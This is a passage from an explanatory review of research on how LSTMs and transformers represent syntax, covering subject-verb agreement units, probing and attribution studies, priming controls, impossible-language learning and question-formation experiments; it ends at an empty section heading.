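For recent large models, the closest test uses rare words instead of random ones. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt BLiMP in versions with common, rare and very rare content words. BLiMP is a standard set of 67 kinds of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The very rare words occur roughly once in 6 to 60 million words of text. One pair is "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist". They tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families, with up to 72 billion parameters.

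The researchers measured how familiar the word combinations were by looking up grammatically linked pairs, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. In the original BLiMP, 9.3 percent of the pairs never occurred in the corpus, compared with 86.3 percent in the version with very rare words. Average accuracy fell only from 79.7 to 76.0 percent, and more than half of that drop also occurred in the version rebuilt with common words. Familiar word pairings therefore explain very little of these models' accuracy.

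Accuracy fell mostly on sentences that require knowledge of a particular word. For example, preferring "Splicers weren't readjusted" to "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowing that one can readjust something but not flounce it. Accuracy fell by 14 points on one type of passive sentence like this. People have trouble with rare words too, since three native speakers who judged a sample of the pairs also did worse on the types that had become harder for the models.

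Agreement accuracy mostly held up, and it improved in one difficult case. When a relative clause with an attractor separated the subject from the verb, average accuracy was only 65.5 percent with common words and about 9 points higher with very rare ones. White and Arase suggest that common words cause errors that rare ones don't. For example, "bags" in "The man bags" can be a verb or a plural noun. English accuracy on joined verbs had also risen when Gulordava's program removed this kind of ambiguity.

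These sentences are strange but not complete nonsense, because the templates control properties such as whether a noun is animate and what kind of object a verb can take. A model could therefore use general knowledge, such as that people antagonize others and taxonomies usually don't, even if its training data never included a jockey antagonizing a reformist.

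## Units inside an LSTM that carry grammatical number

To find out how an LSTM keeps track of the subject, Lakretz and colleagues studied the English LSTM from Gulordava's study, which has two layers of 650 hidden units each. They ablated one unit at a time by setting it to zero, then repeated the agreement tests.

Besides Wikipedia sentences, the researchers used seven sets of generated sentences, each with a single structure and a small vocabulary. The simplest set has sentences like "the boy greets the guy", and the others put adverbs, a name or a second noun between the subject and the verb. Each set has 600 sentences for every combination of singular and plural nouns, so the researchers could see which combinations the LSTM got wrong when a unit was removed.

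Two units stood out, 776 and 988, both in the second layer. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a fall of less than 10 percent.

| Sentence beginning and verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
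| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Both matter most when an attractor follows the subject, but they also help in the adverb sentences, where no other noun comes between the subject and the verb.

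Without unit 776, the network scored 48 percent on "the boys near the car" and 78 percent on "the boys near the cars". The rest of the network therefore does not consistently rely on the nearest noun, which would have given scores of 0 and 100 percent.

Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on Wikipedia sentences from 93.9 to 75.3 percent. Removing unit 988 had no comparable effect on those sentences, so a test on ordinary text alone would have missed that unit. Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings held for networks with other random starting points and other settings.

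### How "boys" survives "car"

In the simple scheme at the start of this report, one unit stored both plural and singular subjects, with opposite signs. The real network uses one unit for plural subjects and another for singular ones, and both store negative values. The table shows unit 776 at each word of "the boys near the car", with idealised gate values.

| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | What happens in the cell |
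|---|---|---|---|
| boys | near 0 | open | old content goes, a negative value comes in |
| near | near 1 | slightly open | the value stays, with a small addition |
| the | near 1 | near 0 | the value stays |
| car | near 1 | near 0 | the value stays, and the output gate opens |

Unit 776 has negative weights to plural verb forms and positive weights to singular ones, so its negative output raises the score of the plural "greet" and lowers that of the singular "greets".

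Unit 988 does the same for singular subjects. Its input gate stays mostly closed at "boys", so it stores little. The two units can also suppress each other through their connections, which helps give the output layer a clear signal.

The input gate is still slightly open at "near", whereas in the ideal solution it would close immediately. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns. In "the bus drivers", for example, the second noun carries the subject's number, and the unit could not store it if the gate had already closed.

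### Ten units that follow the last noun

Removing unit 776 or unit 988 did no harm when the verb directly followed its subject, so the network must also store number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, leaving out both units. They then applied the same classifier at each later word, using only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number.

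The classifier worked well up to the second "the". At the second noun, its score fell to about zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It was consistently wrong there because the activity that had signalled "plural" at "boys" now signalled "singular" for "car". The same test on unit 776 or unit 988 gave high scores all the way to the verb.

The researchers traced part of this short-range signal to ten units in the second layer. Like the long-range units, these have weights to singular and plural verbs that are opposite in sign, but each encodes the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten did.

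The same network therefore has short-range units that follow a surface cue and long-range units that can carry number past it. In "the boy near the cars", the ten short-range units push the network towards "greet", while unit 988 pushes it towards "greets". Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units almost always held the right number even when the network predicted the wrong verb, and they suspect that the short-range units outweighed them. That would explain why attractors still cause errors in networks that mostly get agreement right. One could test this by removing the ten units and checking whether those errors disappear, but the researchers left the interplay between the two groups to later work.

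### A unit that follows phrase structure

The long-range units need a signal for when to store a number and when to protect it. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track syntactic depth, the number of phrases that a sentence has opened but not yet closed. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are".

Syntactic depth tends to grow with a word's position in the sentence, so a unit that only counts words could appear to track depth. The test words were therefore chosen so that depth and position were unrelated. A linear regression on all the hidden units still predicted depth with an R² of 0.85, and a small group of units had unusually large weights in the regression. Removing these units together lowered accuracy on Wikipedia sentences and on most of the generated sets with an attractor.

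The activity of one unit in the group, unit 1150, stays high from the subject to the verb and then drops abruptly. When a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, the activity stays high past that verb and drops only after the main verb.

Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to both number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is active, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units retain the plural number of "boys" when the network reads "car". After the verb, its activity turns negative and pushes the gates the other way, so the number units can store the number of a new subject.

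The weights are good evidence that unit 1150 can control the number units, but weaker evidence that the network depends on it. Each unit, including 1150, was ablated individually, and only ablating 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to chance on the hard sentences. Other units may compensate when 1150 is missing. Setting its activation to zero may also be too small a change, since the signal to update is a negative value. Forcing unit 1150 to a negative value at "near" would be a better test. If it controls the gates, unit 776 should then lose the number of "boys" or let in the number of "car".

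In all seven sets of sentences the subject is the first noun, so the results don't rule out a simple rule that the verb agrees with the first noun. Ignoring the verb of a relative clause does require some sensitivity to structure, though. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that LSTMs use genuine syntactic processing "to some extent".

### Word classes and nesting in plain text

The number units can only store "boys" and ignore "near" if they have some indication of which words are nouns. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, found this information in each word's update to the cell, which is calculated by multiplying the input gate by the candidate. They trained a one-layer LSTM on Wall Street Journal articles without grammatical labels.

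For "her", the words with the most similar updates were "his", "my", "the" and "its", which can all fill the same place in a sentence. When the researchers compared the cell's whole content, the list included "mother", "playing" and "husband", because the cell also holds earlier context. With each word counted once, the largest difference among updates was between nouns and verbs. Other dimensions separated singular from plural nouns and forms like "greet" from forms like "greets". Uses of "that" formed rough clusters, depending on whether the word resembled "if", "this" or "which".

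Shibata and colleagues also trained LSTMs on text with brackets around every phrase. One cell then tracked the number of open brackets with a correlation of 0.998, moving in steps of about 1. The brackets gave the network explicit symbols to count, and the cell behaved much like the position counters in the middle-word task. On plain text, the link between the cell state and nesting depth was weaker. Lakretz's team found an R² of 0.85 in a network trained without brackets, so their result is more relevant to ordinary language models.

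Shibata's team changed nothing inside the network, so these correlations don't show that it uses word classes to choose a verb.

### Where agreement errors begin

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already studied the same English LSTM with probes (also called diagnostic classifiers). A probe on the second layer's cell state identified grammatical number correctly 91 percent of the time in Wikipedia sentences where the network chose the right verb, and 65 percent of the time in sentences where it chose the wrong one.

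The researchers then trained a separate probe for each word position in sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. When the network later chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. So the error came partly from how the network first stored the subject.

Probes trained at the subject transferred poorly to later words, whereas those trained on the words between the subject and the verb transferred well to one another. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred that the network holds number in a short-lived "surface" form and a more lasting "deep" form. This fits the two groups of units that Lakretz's team later identified.

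Giulianelli's team tested whether the network uses the information that the probes detect. They paused the network right after the subject, shifted its cell and hidden states towards the values that the probe associated with the correct number, and then let it continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on Gulordava's English test and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on the nonce versions. The shift affected the network's choice of verb form several words later, so the probe had found something that influences that choice.

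The gains are small in absolute terms, about three of the 41 original sentences and 18 of the 369 nonce ones. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can be used to test a cause but isn't a practical fix.

The two teams locate the errors in different places. In Lakretz's sentences, the long-range units held the right number even when the verb was wrong, while in Giulianelli's the number was unclear from the start. The choice of sentences may explain the difference. "The boy" is clearly a singular subject, whereas Wikipedia has rare nouns, compounds and words that could be either a noun or a verb, any of which a network could misread immediately.

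### Which words the verb's score comes from

In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) measured how much each word contributes to the network's choice between two verb forms. The method starts with the difference between the two forms' scores and works backwards through the network. Wherever the network added several contributions together, the method divides the score among them in proportion to their size. Each word ends up with a share, which is positive if the word supported the choice and negative if it opposed it.

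If the network matches verbs with their subjects, the subject should have the largest share in absolute value. The table shows how often the subject had the largest share and how accurate the network was, both in percent. The network is again the English LSTM from Gulordava's study.

| Example | Accuracy | Subject has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100 | 65 |
| The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87 | 46 |
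| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84 | 32 |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69 | 16 |
| The officers the parents hate laugh | 57 | 20 |

Across ten constructions, the network's accuracy correlated at 0.65 with how often the subject had the largest share. Hao concludes that the network's success on agreement doesn't come from spurious correlations. The exception is the object relative clause, in the last two rows, where the main subject is the object of the clause's verb. Here "parents" and "hate" outweighed "officers", and Hao attributes the network's small margin above the 50 percent chance level to surface cues.

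Some of Hao's other results make the general conclusion look too strong. For sentences like the one about the surgeon, the subject had the largest share in only 32 percent of cases and the misleading noun in 28 percent. Capitalising the "the" at the start of these sentences raised accuracy from only 65 percent to 84 percent. Hao's explanation is that "The" appears almost only at the start of a sentence and so hints at which noun is the subject, but this is a surface cue that favours the first noun.

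In "The farmers smile and swim", much of the score came from "smile" and "and". The network seems to have copied the number of the earlier verb, which works for this construction but doesn't require finding the subject.

Attribution shows how a score added up in one pass through an unaltered network. It can't show what the network would have done without a given word, because the other words might have compensated for its absence.

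### Attractors on the same path

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, followed number through the gates as well as back to the words. They used Lakretz's network and sentence types. For each subject they built a number-neutral embedding, halfway between those of "boy" and "boys", and calculated how moving from it to the real word changes the lead of the right verb form over the wrong one. The chain rule of calculus splits this influence among all the routes through the network:

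    influence = sum over all paths of (product of the derivatives along the path)

The longest sentences have more than 40,000 paths. The strongest one runs from the subject through the first layer to the second layer's cell state and stays there until the verb. It carries only 3 to 7 percent of the positive influence in those sentences, but that is far more than an average path carries. The two most influential units on this path are the ones Lakretz's team had found by ablation.

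An attractor has an equivalent path, which starts at its own position and favours the wrong verb. To test this, Lu and colleagues replaced the values that carry the attractor's path with their averages. Accuracy rose from 74 to 94 percent for singular subjects with a plural attractor, and from 80 to 92 percent for plural subjects with a singular attractor. Removing the subject's path lowered average accuracy to about 50 percent. Because these experiments intervene on the network, they support a causal claim that the derivatives alone would not. But the starting accuracies of 74 and 80 percent are well below Lakretz's 87.2 and 92.0 percent for the same network and types of sentence, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

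The two studies differ on what the long-range units do. Lu and colleagues found that both units carry number whether the subject is singular or plural, and that they matter most even when the verb directly follows the subject. In Lakretz's ablations, each unit mattered for only one number, and neither mattered when the subject and verb were adjacent. Lu's team suggests that zero is not a neutral value for these units, so fixing them at zero may favour one verb form.

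Redundancy could also explain the result for adjacent words. A unit can contribute to agreement in "the boys greet" even if other units would be enough without it. Ablating the unit would then have little effect, but measuring its influence in the intact network would still show its contribution.

Their accounts of attractor errors also differ. Lakretz's team attributes them to competition from the short-range units, while in Lu's analysis the attractor leaks into the long-range units themselves. Lu's removal test can't distinguish these explanations because it averages the inputs to both short-range and long-range units at the attractor.

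### Agreement mechanisms in transformers

A transformer doesn't have to preserve the number of "keys" while processing "cabinet" in the way an LSTM does, because it keeps a separate state for each word and can use information from any of them later. Attention heads, the parallel attention mechanisms within each layer, do most of the selecting among these states. A head that took number from the nearest noun would be the counterpart of the LSTM's short-range units.

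In the billion-parameter Pythia model, Yao and colleagues narrowed the main route for agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns. The head carries this signal to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons adjust the scores of the verb forms. Replacing the whole circuit's activity with average values removed 78 percent of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing it with activity from the same sentence with the subject's number switched moved the preference 83 percent of the way to the other verb.

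The circuit also works when no noun intervenes, though the two figures drop to 67 and 78 percent. In Lakretz's LSTM, by contrast, removing either long-range unit did not harm adjacent agreement. The circuit is only part of the mechanism, since a weaker second head also carries number and the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. Yao's team did not look for components that track the last noun, so the model's remaining attractor errors could come from such components or from a leak in the main circuit.

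GPT-2 has four heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, forced all four to attend to a distractor instead, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is". They then compared the probabilities of "blooming", which suits the flower, and "made", which suits the bed. The average score over their sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 means that the model treats the correct noun as the subject and 0 means that it treats the distractor as the subject.

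The model still favoured the real subject, and on this measure the effect was not reliably larger than that of redirecting four random heads. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a larger effect for the four chosen heads. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model also stores information about the subject elsewhere, which would be redundancy like the LSTM's. But their test concerns which noun the model describes, not whether it chooses "is" or "are", and it doesn't reveal a last-noun cue.

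Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied verb forms in 29 languages and five families of open models, including Llama and Qwen. They copied the output of single attention heads from one prompt to another and found that languages with agreement partly share the heads that restore the right verb ending. Their prompts put the subject pronoun directly before the verb, so a model that relied only on the last noun or pronoun would have passed.

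## Networks trained on scrambled text and unnatural word orders

The nearest-noun rule is an obvious shortcut in agreement tests, but shortcuts in other tests are harder to spot. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, argue that experimenters should also give each test to a model that cannot represent phrase structure. If that model passes, an LSTM passing the same test is not evidence that it has learned syntax.

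This check matters most when a program builds the test sentences from templates. Templates let researchers study constructions that are rare in ordinary text, but they also make the sentences much more alike than natural ones, which gives a network extra regularities to use.

### Priming an LSTM with twenty sentences

Kodner and Gupta showed the problem by repeating an experiment from Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen's *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019). The experiment borrows a method from psychology. After reading sentences like "The boy threw the ball to the dog", people expect "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" more than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". Psychologists call this syntactic priming and take it as evidence that people represent the structure the sentences share.

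Prasad and colleagues primed a trained LSTM language model by training it further on 20 sentences with the same structure. Before and after this training, they measured the model's surprisal (its loss per word, averaged over the sentence) on 50 new sentences. The drop in surprisal is the adaptation effect. Surprisal drops more for sentences that were more surprising to begin with, so the researchers corrected for that.

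They tested 75 LSTMs on seven structures, including these four:

- The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country. (object relative clause)
- The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country. (the same clause, reduced by leaving out "that")
- The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country. (passive relative clause)
- The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country. (two joined verbs, no relative clause)

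The 20 sentences shared only function words and some modifiers with the 50 test sentences. For all seven structures, surprisal fell further when the test sentences had the same structure as the 20 sentences. In the regression results, the extra fall was between 0.2 and 0.5 per word. Relative clauses also primed other kinds of relative clause more than they primed joined verbs, but the extra fall was only about 0.08. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the LSTMs track abstract properties of sentences.

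As a control, the researchers used networks with no training except the 20 sentences. These networks could connect the two sets only through shared function words. The trained networks separated the structures better than the untrained ones, except when the researchers grouped all relative clauses together. The untrained networks could probably do as well there because "and" occurs in every sentence with joined verbs and in none of the others, even though no function word occurs in every type of relative clause.

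### Passing the test without syntax

Kodner and Gupta ran the priming test on an n-gram model that uses at most three preceding words. Surprisal fell more for the matching structure in six of the seven cases. Even two adjacent words can be enough to distinguish some structures, since "that the" often occurs in object relative clauses but never in subject relative clauses such as "the employee that welcomed the conspiracy".

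In their other control, they used the same trained LSTMs as the original study but randomly shuffled the words in each of the 20 sentences. The passive example might become "by country the that employee divided was the conspiracy the welcomed". They kept the test sentences in normal order. Surprisal again fell further for the matching structure in six of the seven cases.

The table compares effect sizes for passive and object relative clauses. Each number is the adaptation effect minus the effect when the two sets matched only in whether they were passive.

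| The two sets match in | n-gram model | LSTM, shuffled sentences | LSTM, intact sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| passive and reduction | +0.016 | +0.12 | +0.171 |
| reduction only | −0.019 | 0 | −0.058 |
| neither | −0.022 | −0.10 | −0.143 |

The effect grows from the bottom row to the top by 0.31 with intact sentences and by 0.22 with shuffled ones, so about 70 percent of this growth remains when the 20 sentences have no meaningful word order.

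Shuffling a sentence keeps its function words. "By" and "was" still mark a passive clause, and "that" is still missing from a reduced relative clause. Shuffling also keeps the content words, which can distinguish structures that function words can't. Object relative clauses and active subject relative clauses both contain "that", but the sentence templates had to make sense, so the main verb had to suit its subject. For example, a conspiracy "divided the country", whereas an employee "searched the buildings". A network could therefore become primed for verbs that go with people instead of for a type of clause.

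The result undermines the use of stronger priming between matching structures as evidence that the LSTM represents those structures. Prasad and colleagues had counted any reliable difference as a success, and by that standard both controls mostly succeed. Intact sentences still produced larger effects than either control, so the result doesn't show that LSTMs lack syntax. Kodner and Gupta suspect that short-range word order and similar vocabulary together account for the remaining difference, but they didn't test a model that combined the two.

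The shuffled control also does not fully remove syntax, because those LSTMs had already been trained on ordinary Wikipedia text and only the 20 extra sentences were shuffled. A network that had learned to connect "by" with passive clauses could use that knowledge even on a shuffled sentence. The n-gram model is a cleaner control, and its effects are tiny.

A later priming study, *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), controlled for shared words and similar meanings. Most of its models still showed some priming for most constructions, so vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of the effect.

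### Agreement in structures that no human language has

Scrambled text can also show what kinds of grammar a network can learn. Mitchell and Bowers (*Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, 2020) retrained Gulordava's English LSTM on about 90 million words of altered Wikipedia text. They inserted a marker at a random point in each sentence and changed what came after it in one of three ways. They tested agreement across the marker on Gulordava's English sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard error over four or five training runs (the paper gives both counts).

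| Training text | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary English | The man whose dog barks likes apples | 79.3 ± 2.5 |
| the rest of the sentence reversed | The man whose dog MARKER apples likes barks | 79.3 ± 1.6 |
| one word repeated 23 times | The dog MARKER bark bark … bark barks | 73.2 ± 4.6 |
| every later word replaced by another, using a fixed code | The man whose dog MARKER and copy Simpson | 75.6 ± 1.7 |

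In the reversed sentences, other words separate "dog" from "barks", splitting the clause "whose dog barks" in two. In the repetition test, the repeated word is the wrong form of the verb, so the network has to count to 23 to know when to switch to the right form. In the coded sentences, the network has to learn singular and plural forms in two vocabularies at once.

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but with so few runs, the experiment could easily have missed a true drop of 10 points on the repetition text. Mitchell and Bowers also didn't test a model without syntax. The scores show that the LSTM learned to predict the verb's number across the marker, but not which rule it used, because a network that matched the verb to the last noun before the marker would also get the examples with "dog" right.

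To see how the network stored what it had learned, they calculated which of its weights matter for each choice of verb:

    g = gradient of [score("barks") − score("bark")] with respect to the weights
    similarity = (g1 · g2) / (|g1| |g2|)

The gradient g lists how much a small change in each weight would alter the singular form's lead. Training on one sentence also changes the network's choice in another if their similarity is near 1, but barely affects it if the similarity is near 0.

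In the network trained on ordinary English, the typical similarity between different verbs after the same beginning was 0.35. For entirely different sentences it was close to 0, which suggests the network has no single mechanism for agreement. Most similarities were positive even when one sentence needed a singular verb and the other a plural one. Training on "the dog barks" would therefore tend to favour the singular after "the cats" too, whereas training a shared agreement rule should favour the plural.

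In the network trained on partly reversed text, the normal and reversed versions of a sentence had a typical similarity of 0.7. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.35 for different verbs, because the two versions share both their opening words and their verb.

Mitchell and Bowers infer that the LSTM learns differently from people. They cite a 2003 brain-imaging study in which Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese and invented ones, such as putting the negation marker after the third word. The learners mastered both kinds but responded faster to the real rules. Learning the real rules was associated with more activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, and learning the invented ones with less. The LSTM, by contrast, used many of the same weights for natural and unnatural sentences.

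The human evidence is therefore about speed and brain activity. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that the learners in that study became about as accurate on the invented version of Italian as on the real one, and at a similar rate. An LSTM that learns an unnatural structure as accurately as a natural one resembles people on that measure.

### Word orders that LSTMs find harder

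Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull cited Mitchell and Bowers in the New York Times in 2023, when they wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well. But LSTMs and transformers do find some word orders harder than others, namely those with a higher m-local entropy, as Someya and colleagues found. In symbols, this measure is:

    H_m = average over c of [ −sum over y of P(y | c) log P(y | c) ]

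Here c is a run of m−1 words, weighted by how often it occurs, and y is the word that follows or the end of the sentence.

A small invented language shows how reordering changes this measure. Each sentence is "red wine" or "green tea" followed by "fresh bread" or "hard cheese", with all four combinations equally likely. Someone who sees only the previous word (m = 2) knows that "wine" follows "red", that "bread" follows "fresh", and that the sentence ends after "bread". Only the word after "wine" is uncertain, by 1 bit, so the uncertainty averages 0.25 bits over the four positions.

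Moving the even-numbered words to the front gives "wine bread red fresh". No word helps to predict the next one, and the average is now 0.75 bits. A reader who remembers the whole sentence still faces 2 bits of uncertainty in total, because "red" is certain once "wine" has occurred.

Someya and colleagues made 123 reordered versions of a newspaper corpus of about 200,000 sentences. With m = 4, local entropy was 2.92 for the original corpus, 2.98 when each sentence was reversed, 3.76 when the even-numbered words came first, and 4.60 when all sentences of the same length were put in the same random order. Across all the versions, local entropy predicted the LSTM's test loss with an R² of 0.922, and it predicted a transformer's almost as well.

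The relation was much weaker in 225 randomly generated artificial languages. Within groups of similar languages, the LSTM's correlations ranged from about 0.12 to 0.70. Someya and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational and doesn't identify how local uncertainty slows learning.

These results are compatible with those of Mitchell and Bowers, whose alterations probably had little effect on local predictability. Reversal keeps neighbouring words together, a block of repeated words is easy to predict, and a fixed code preserves the patterns among the words it replaces. An LSTM can learn much better from text in which nearby words are informative and still learn equally well whether or not the text's phrase structure resembles that of a human language.

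### The dispute over impossible languages

Most later experiments on this question use transformers. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 on English and on various altered versions of it, and found that it learned English more efficiently.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reply that GPT-2 learned several of the altered versions almost as easily as English. The hardest version was random shuffling, which has no order to learn. Another difficult version had a separate word order for each sentence length, so it amounted to many languages at once. They argue that any learner should have more trouble with these, whether or not it has a bias towards human language. The reversible reorderings in Someya's study avoid the problem with random shuffling, but a separate order for each length is still a more complicated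 rule.

Results from other languages don't support a clear boundary between real and impossible languages either. In *Anything Goes*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, but that the real languages as a group were not easier to learn than the altered ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that GPT-2 often learned the impossible version of a language better than the real one.

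By contrast, *You Can't Fight in Here!*, which shares authors with the 2024 study, treats the pattern of models' successes and failures as more informative than a single verdict on whether they can learn impossible languages. A general learner may have biases that suit language, such as a bias toward local predictability, but none specific to language.

Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained LSTMs and GPT-2 on English, reversed English, and a version of English that puts "NOT" at the start of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of the others. The LSTMs' results differed only slightly between the three. On a corpus of about 100 million words, GPT-2's final loss was 2.81 on English, 2.73 with the "NOT" rule and 3.54 on reversed English. Wang and Ma suggest that transformers have a bias towards natural language that LSTMs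 lack.

But Wang and Ma trained each model only once per condition, and their GPT-2 result for reversed English is hard to reconcile with others. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reversal raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1.1 percent. That is an increase of about 0.01 in loss, compared with 0.73 in Wang and Ma's experiment. The smaller increase fits the tiny change in local entropy, as does reversal's small effect on the LSTMs, so the contrast between the architectures may come from something peculiar to the single GPT-2 run.

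Jia and colleagues also argue that the difficulty shrinks as models grow. Using a separate word order for each sentence length raised perplexity by 58.3 percent in GPT-2 and by 17.0 percent in Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The larger models had also already trained on vast amounts of ordinary text, so size is not the only difference. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the increase stayed at about 22 percent from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion.

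### Choosing a control

When an LSTM passes a test, that is evidence it learned a rule only if a model without access to the rule fails on the same sentences. For tests of syntax, one such control would be an LSTM trained from the start on text with the words of every sentence shuffled. It could learn which words are common and which occur together, but nothing about their order. If it passed, that information would be enough to pass the test. Kodner and Gupta's shuffled control doesn't meet this condition because it had already been trained on ordinary text.

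The control should also fail only because it lacks the rule. An LSTM that beats an n-gram model, for example, may do so only because it has a longer memory. Linzen's noun-only networks are a more informative control because they could retain every noun but were given no function words.

The experimenter also has to decide in advance how far the LSTM must outperform the control. With 75 networks and hundreds of test sentences, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, as it was for the n-gram model in the priming test.

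## Choosing between two rules in question formation

An alternative to adding a control model is to train the network on data that fit two rules equally well, then test it on sentences where the rules disagree. The standard example is how English turns statements into questions.

To turn "My walrus can giggle" into the question "Can my walrus giggle?", we move the helping verb "can", called an auxiliary, to the front. A rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence gives this result using only word order. Moving the auxiliary of the main clause also works, but this rule requires information about phrase structure. The two rules give different results when the subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary.

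| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main-clause auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus can giggle | Can my walrus giggle? | Can my walrus giggle? |
| My walrus that will eat can giggle | Will my walrus that eat can giggle? | Can my walrus that will eat giggle? |

Only the main-clause rule is right for English. Noam Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear questions like the one at the bottom right, yet they all learn this rule, so they must be born with a bias towards rules based on phrase structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, though some dispute that such questions are so rare. Recurrent networks have no such built-in bias, so researchers can use them to test whether a learner needs one.

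### Leaving out the deciding questions

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained pairs of recurrent networks on 120,000 sentences generated from a 66-word vocabulary. In each pair, the encoder reads a statement, and the decoder must either copy it or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end of the statement.

The training questions came only from statements in which the first auxiliary is also the main one, such as "the newt can confuse my yak who will sleep". Statements with a relative clause on the subject appeared only in the copying task. Without them, the training data would have given a network no evidence that subjects can contain relative clauses. The frequencies in the paper imply that these copied statements made up about a quarter of the training examples, or nearly 30,000 sentences.

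Both rules fit every training question, so those questions don't favor either one. The rule a network applies to the withheld questions must depend on its own tendencies or on indirect cues elsewhere in the data.

The researchers tested each network on 10,000 withheld questions and scored only the first word, which identifies the auxiliary the network moved. They left out sentences whose two auxiliaries were the same.

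They also compared two artificial languages. One used the auxiliaries "can", "could", "will" and "would", which go with any subject. The other used "do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't", which agree with the subject in number.

### Which auxiliary the networks moved

McCoy and colleagues tested simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with and without attention, which gives the decoder access to the encoder's earlier states. They trained every combination from 100 random starting points in each language, 1,200 networks in all. All except the simple recurrent network without attention produced more than 94 percent of ordinary test outputs exactly right.

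The table shows how the networks handled the withheld questions. The last column gives the percentage of questions they got completely right in the language with agreement.

| Network | Auxiliary it put first | Whole question correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, no attention | no clear preference, often one not in the statement | 0.0 |
| Simple, attention | no clear preference, often one not in the statement | 1.0 |
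| GRU, no attention | the first, nearly always | 0.8 |
| GRU, attention | usually the main one | 3.3 |
| LSTM, no attention | the first, nearly always in most runs | 4.6 |
| LSTM, attention | the first, nearly always in most runs | 13.3 |

Only the GRU with attention moved the main auxiliary clearly more often than the first. However, the results varied widely with the initial weights. Most LSTMs with attention moved the first auxiliary, but one moved the main auxiliary almost every time. A researcher who had trained only that network would have drawn the opposite conclusion about LSTMs.

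Choosing the right first word also does not mean that a model has applied the rule. In 24 percent of its outputs, the GRU with attention put the second auxiliary at the front but deleted the first, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim". In another 21 percent, it put the second auxiliary at the front and deleted neither. It put the second auxiliary at the front and deleted it from its original position, as English requires, in only 3 percent. Children also make the mistake of deleting neither auxiliary, but Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama never observed the first mistake in their 1987 study of children's questions.

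McCoy and colleagues trained probes on the encoder's final state. Probes on the LSTMs' states identified the main auxiliary well, so the LSTMs did not fail for lack of that information. These probes could also identify the sentence's fourth word, which is useful only for rules based on position. Probes on the state of the GRU with attention identified the main auxiliary but did poorly on the fourth word. The researchers suggest that this GRU generalized better because it ignored information about word order, and that the LSTMs learned a rule based on the first auxiliary.

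### How agreement can point to the main-clause rule

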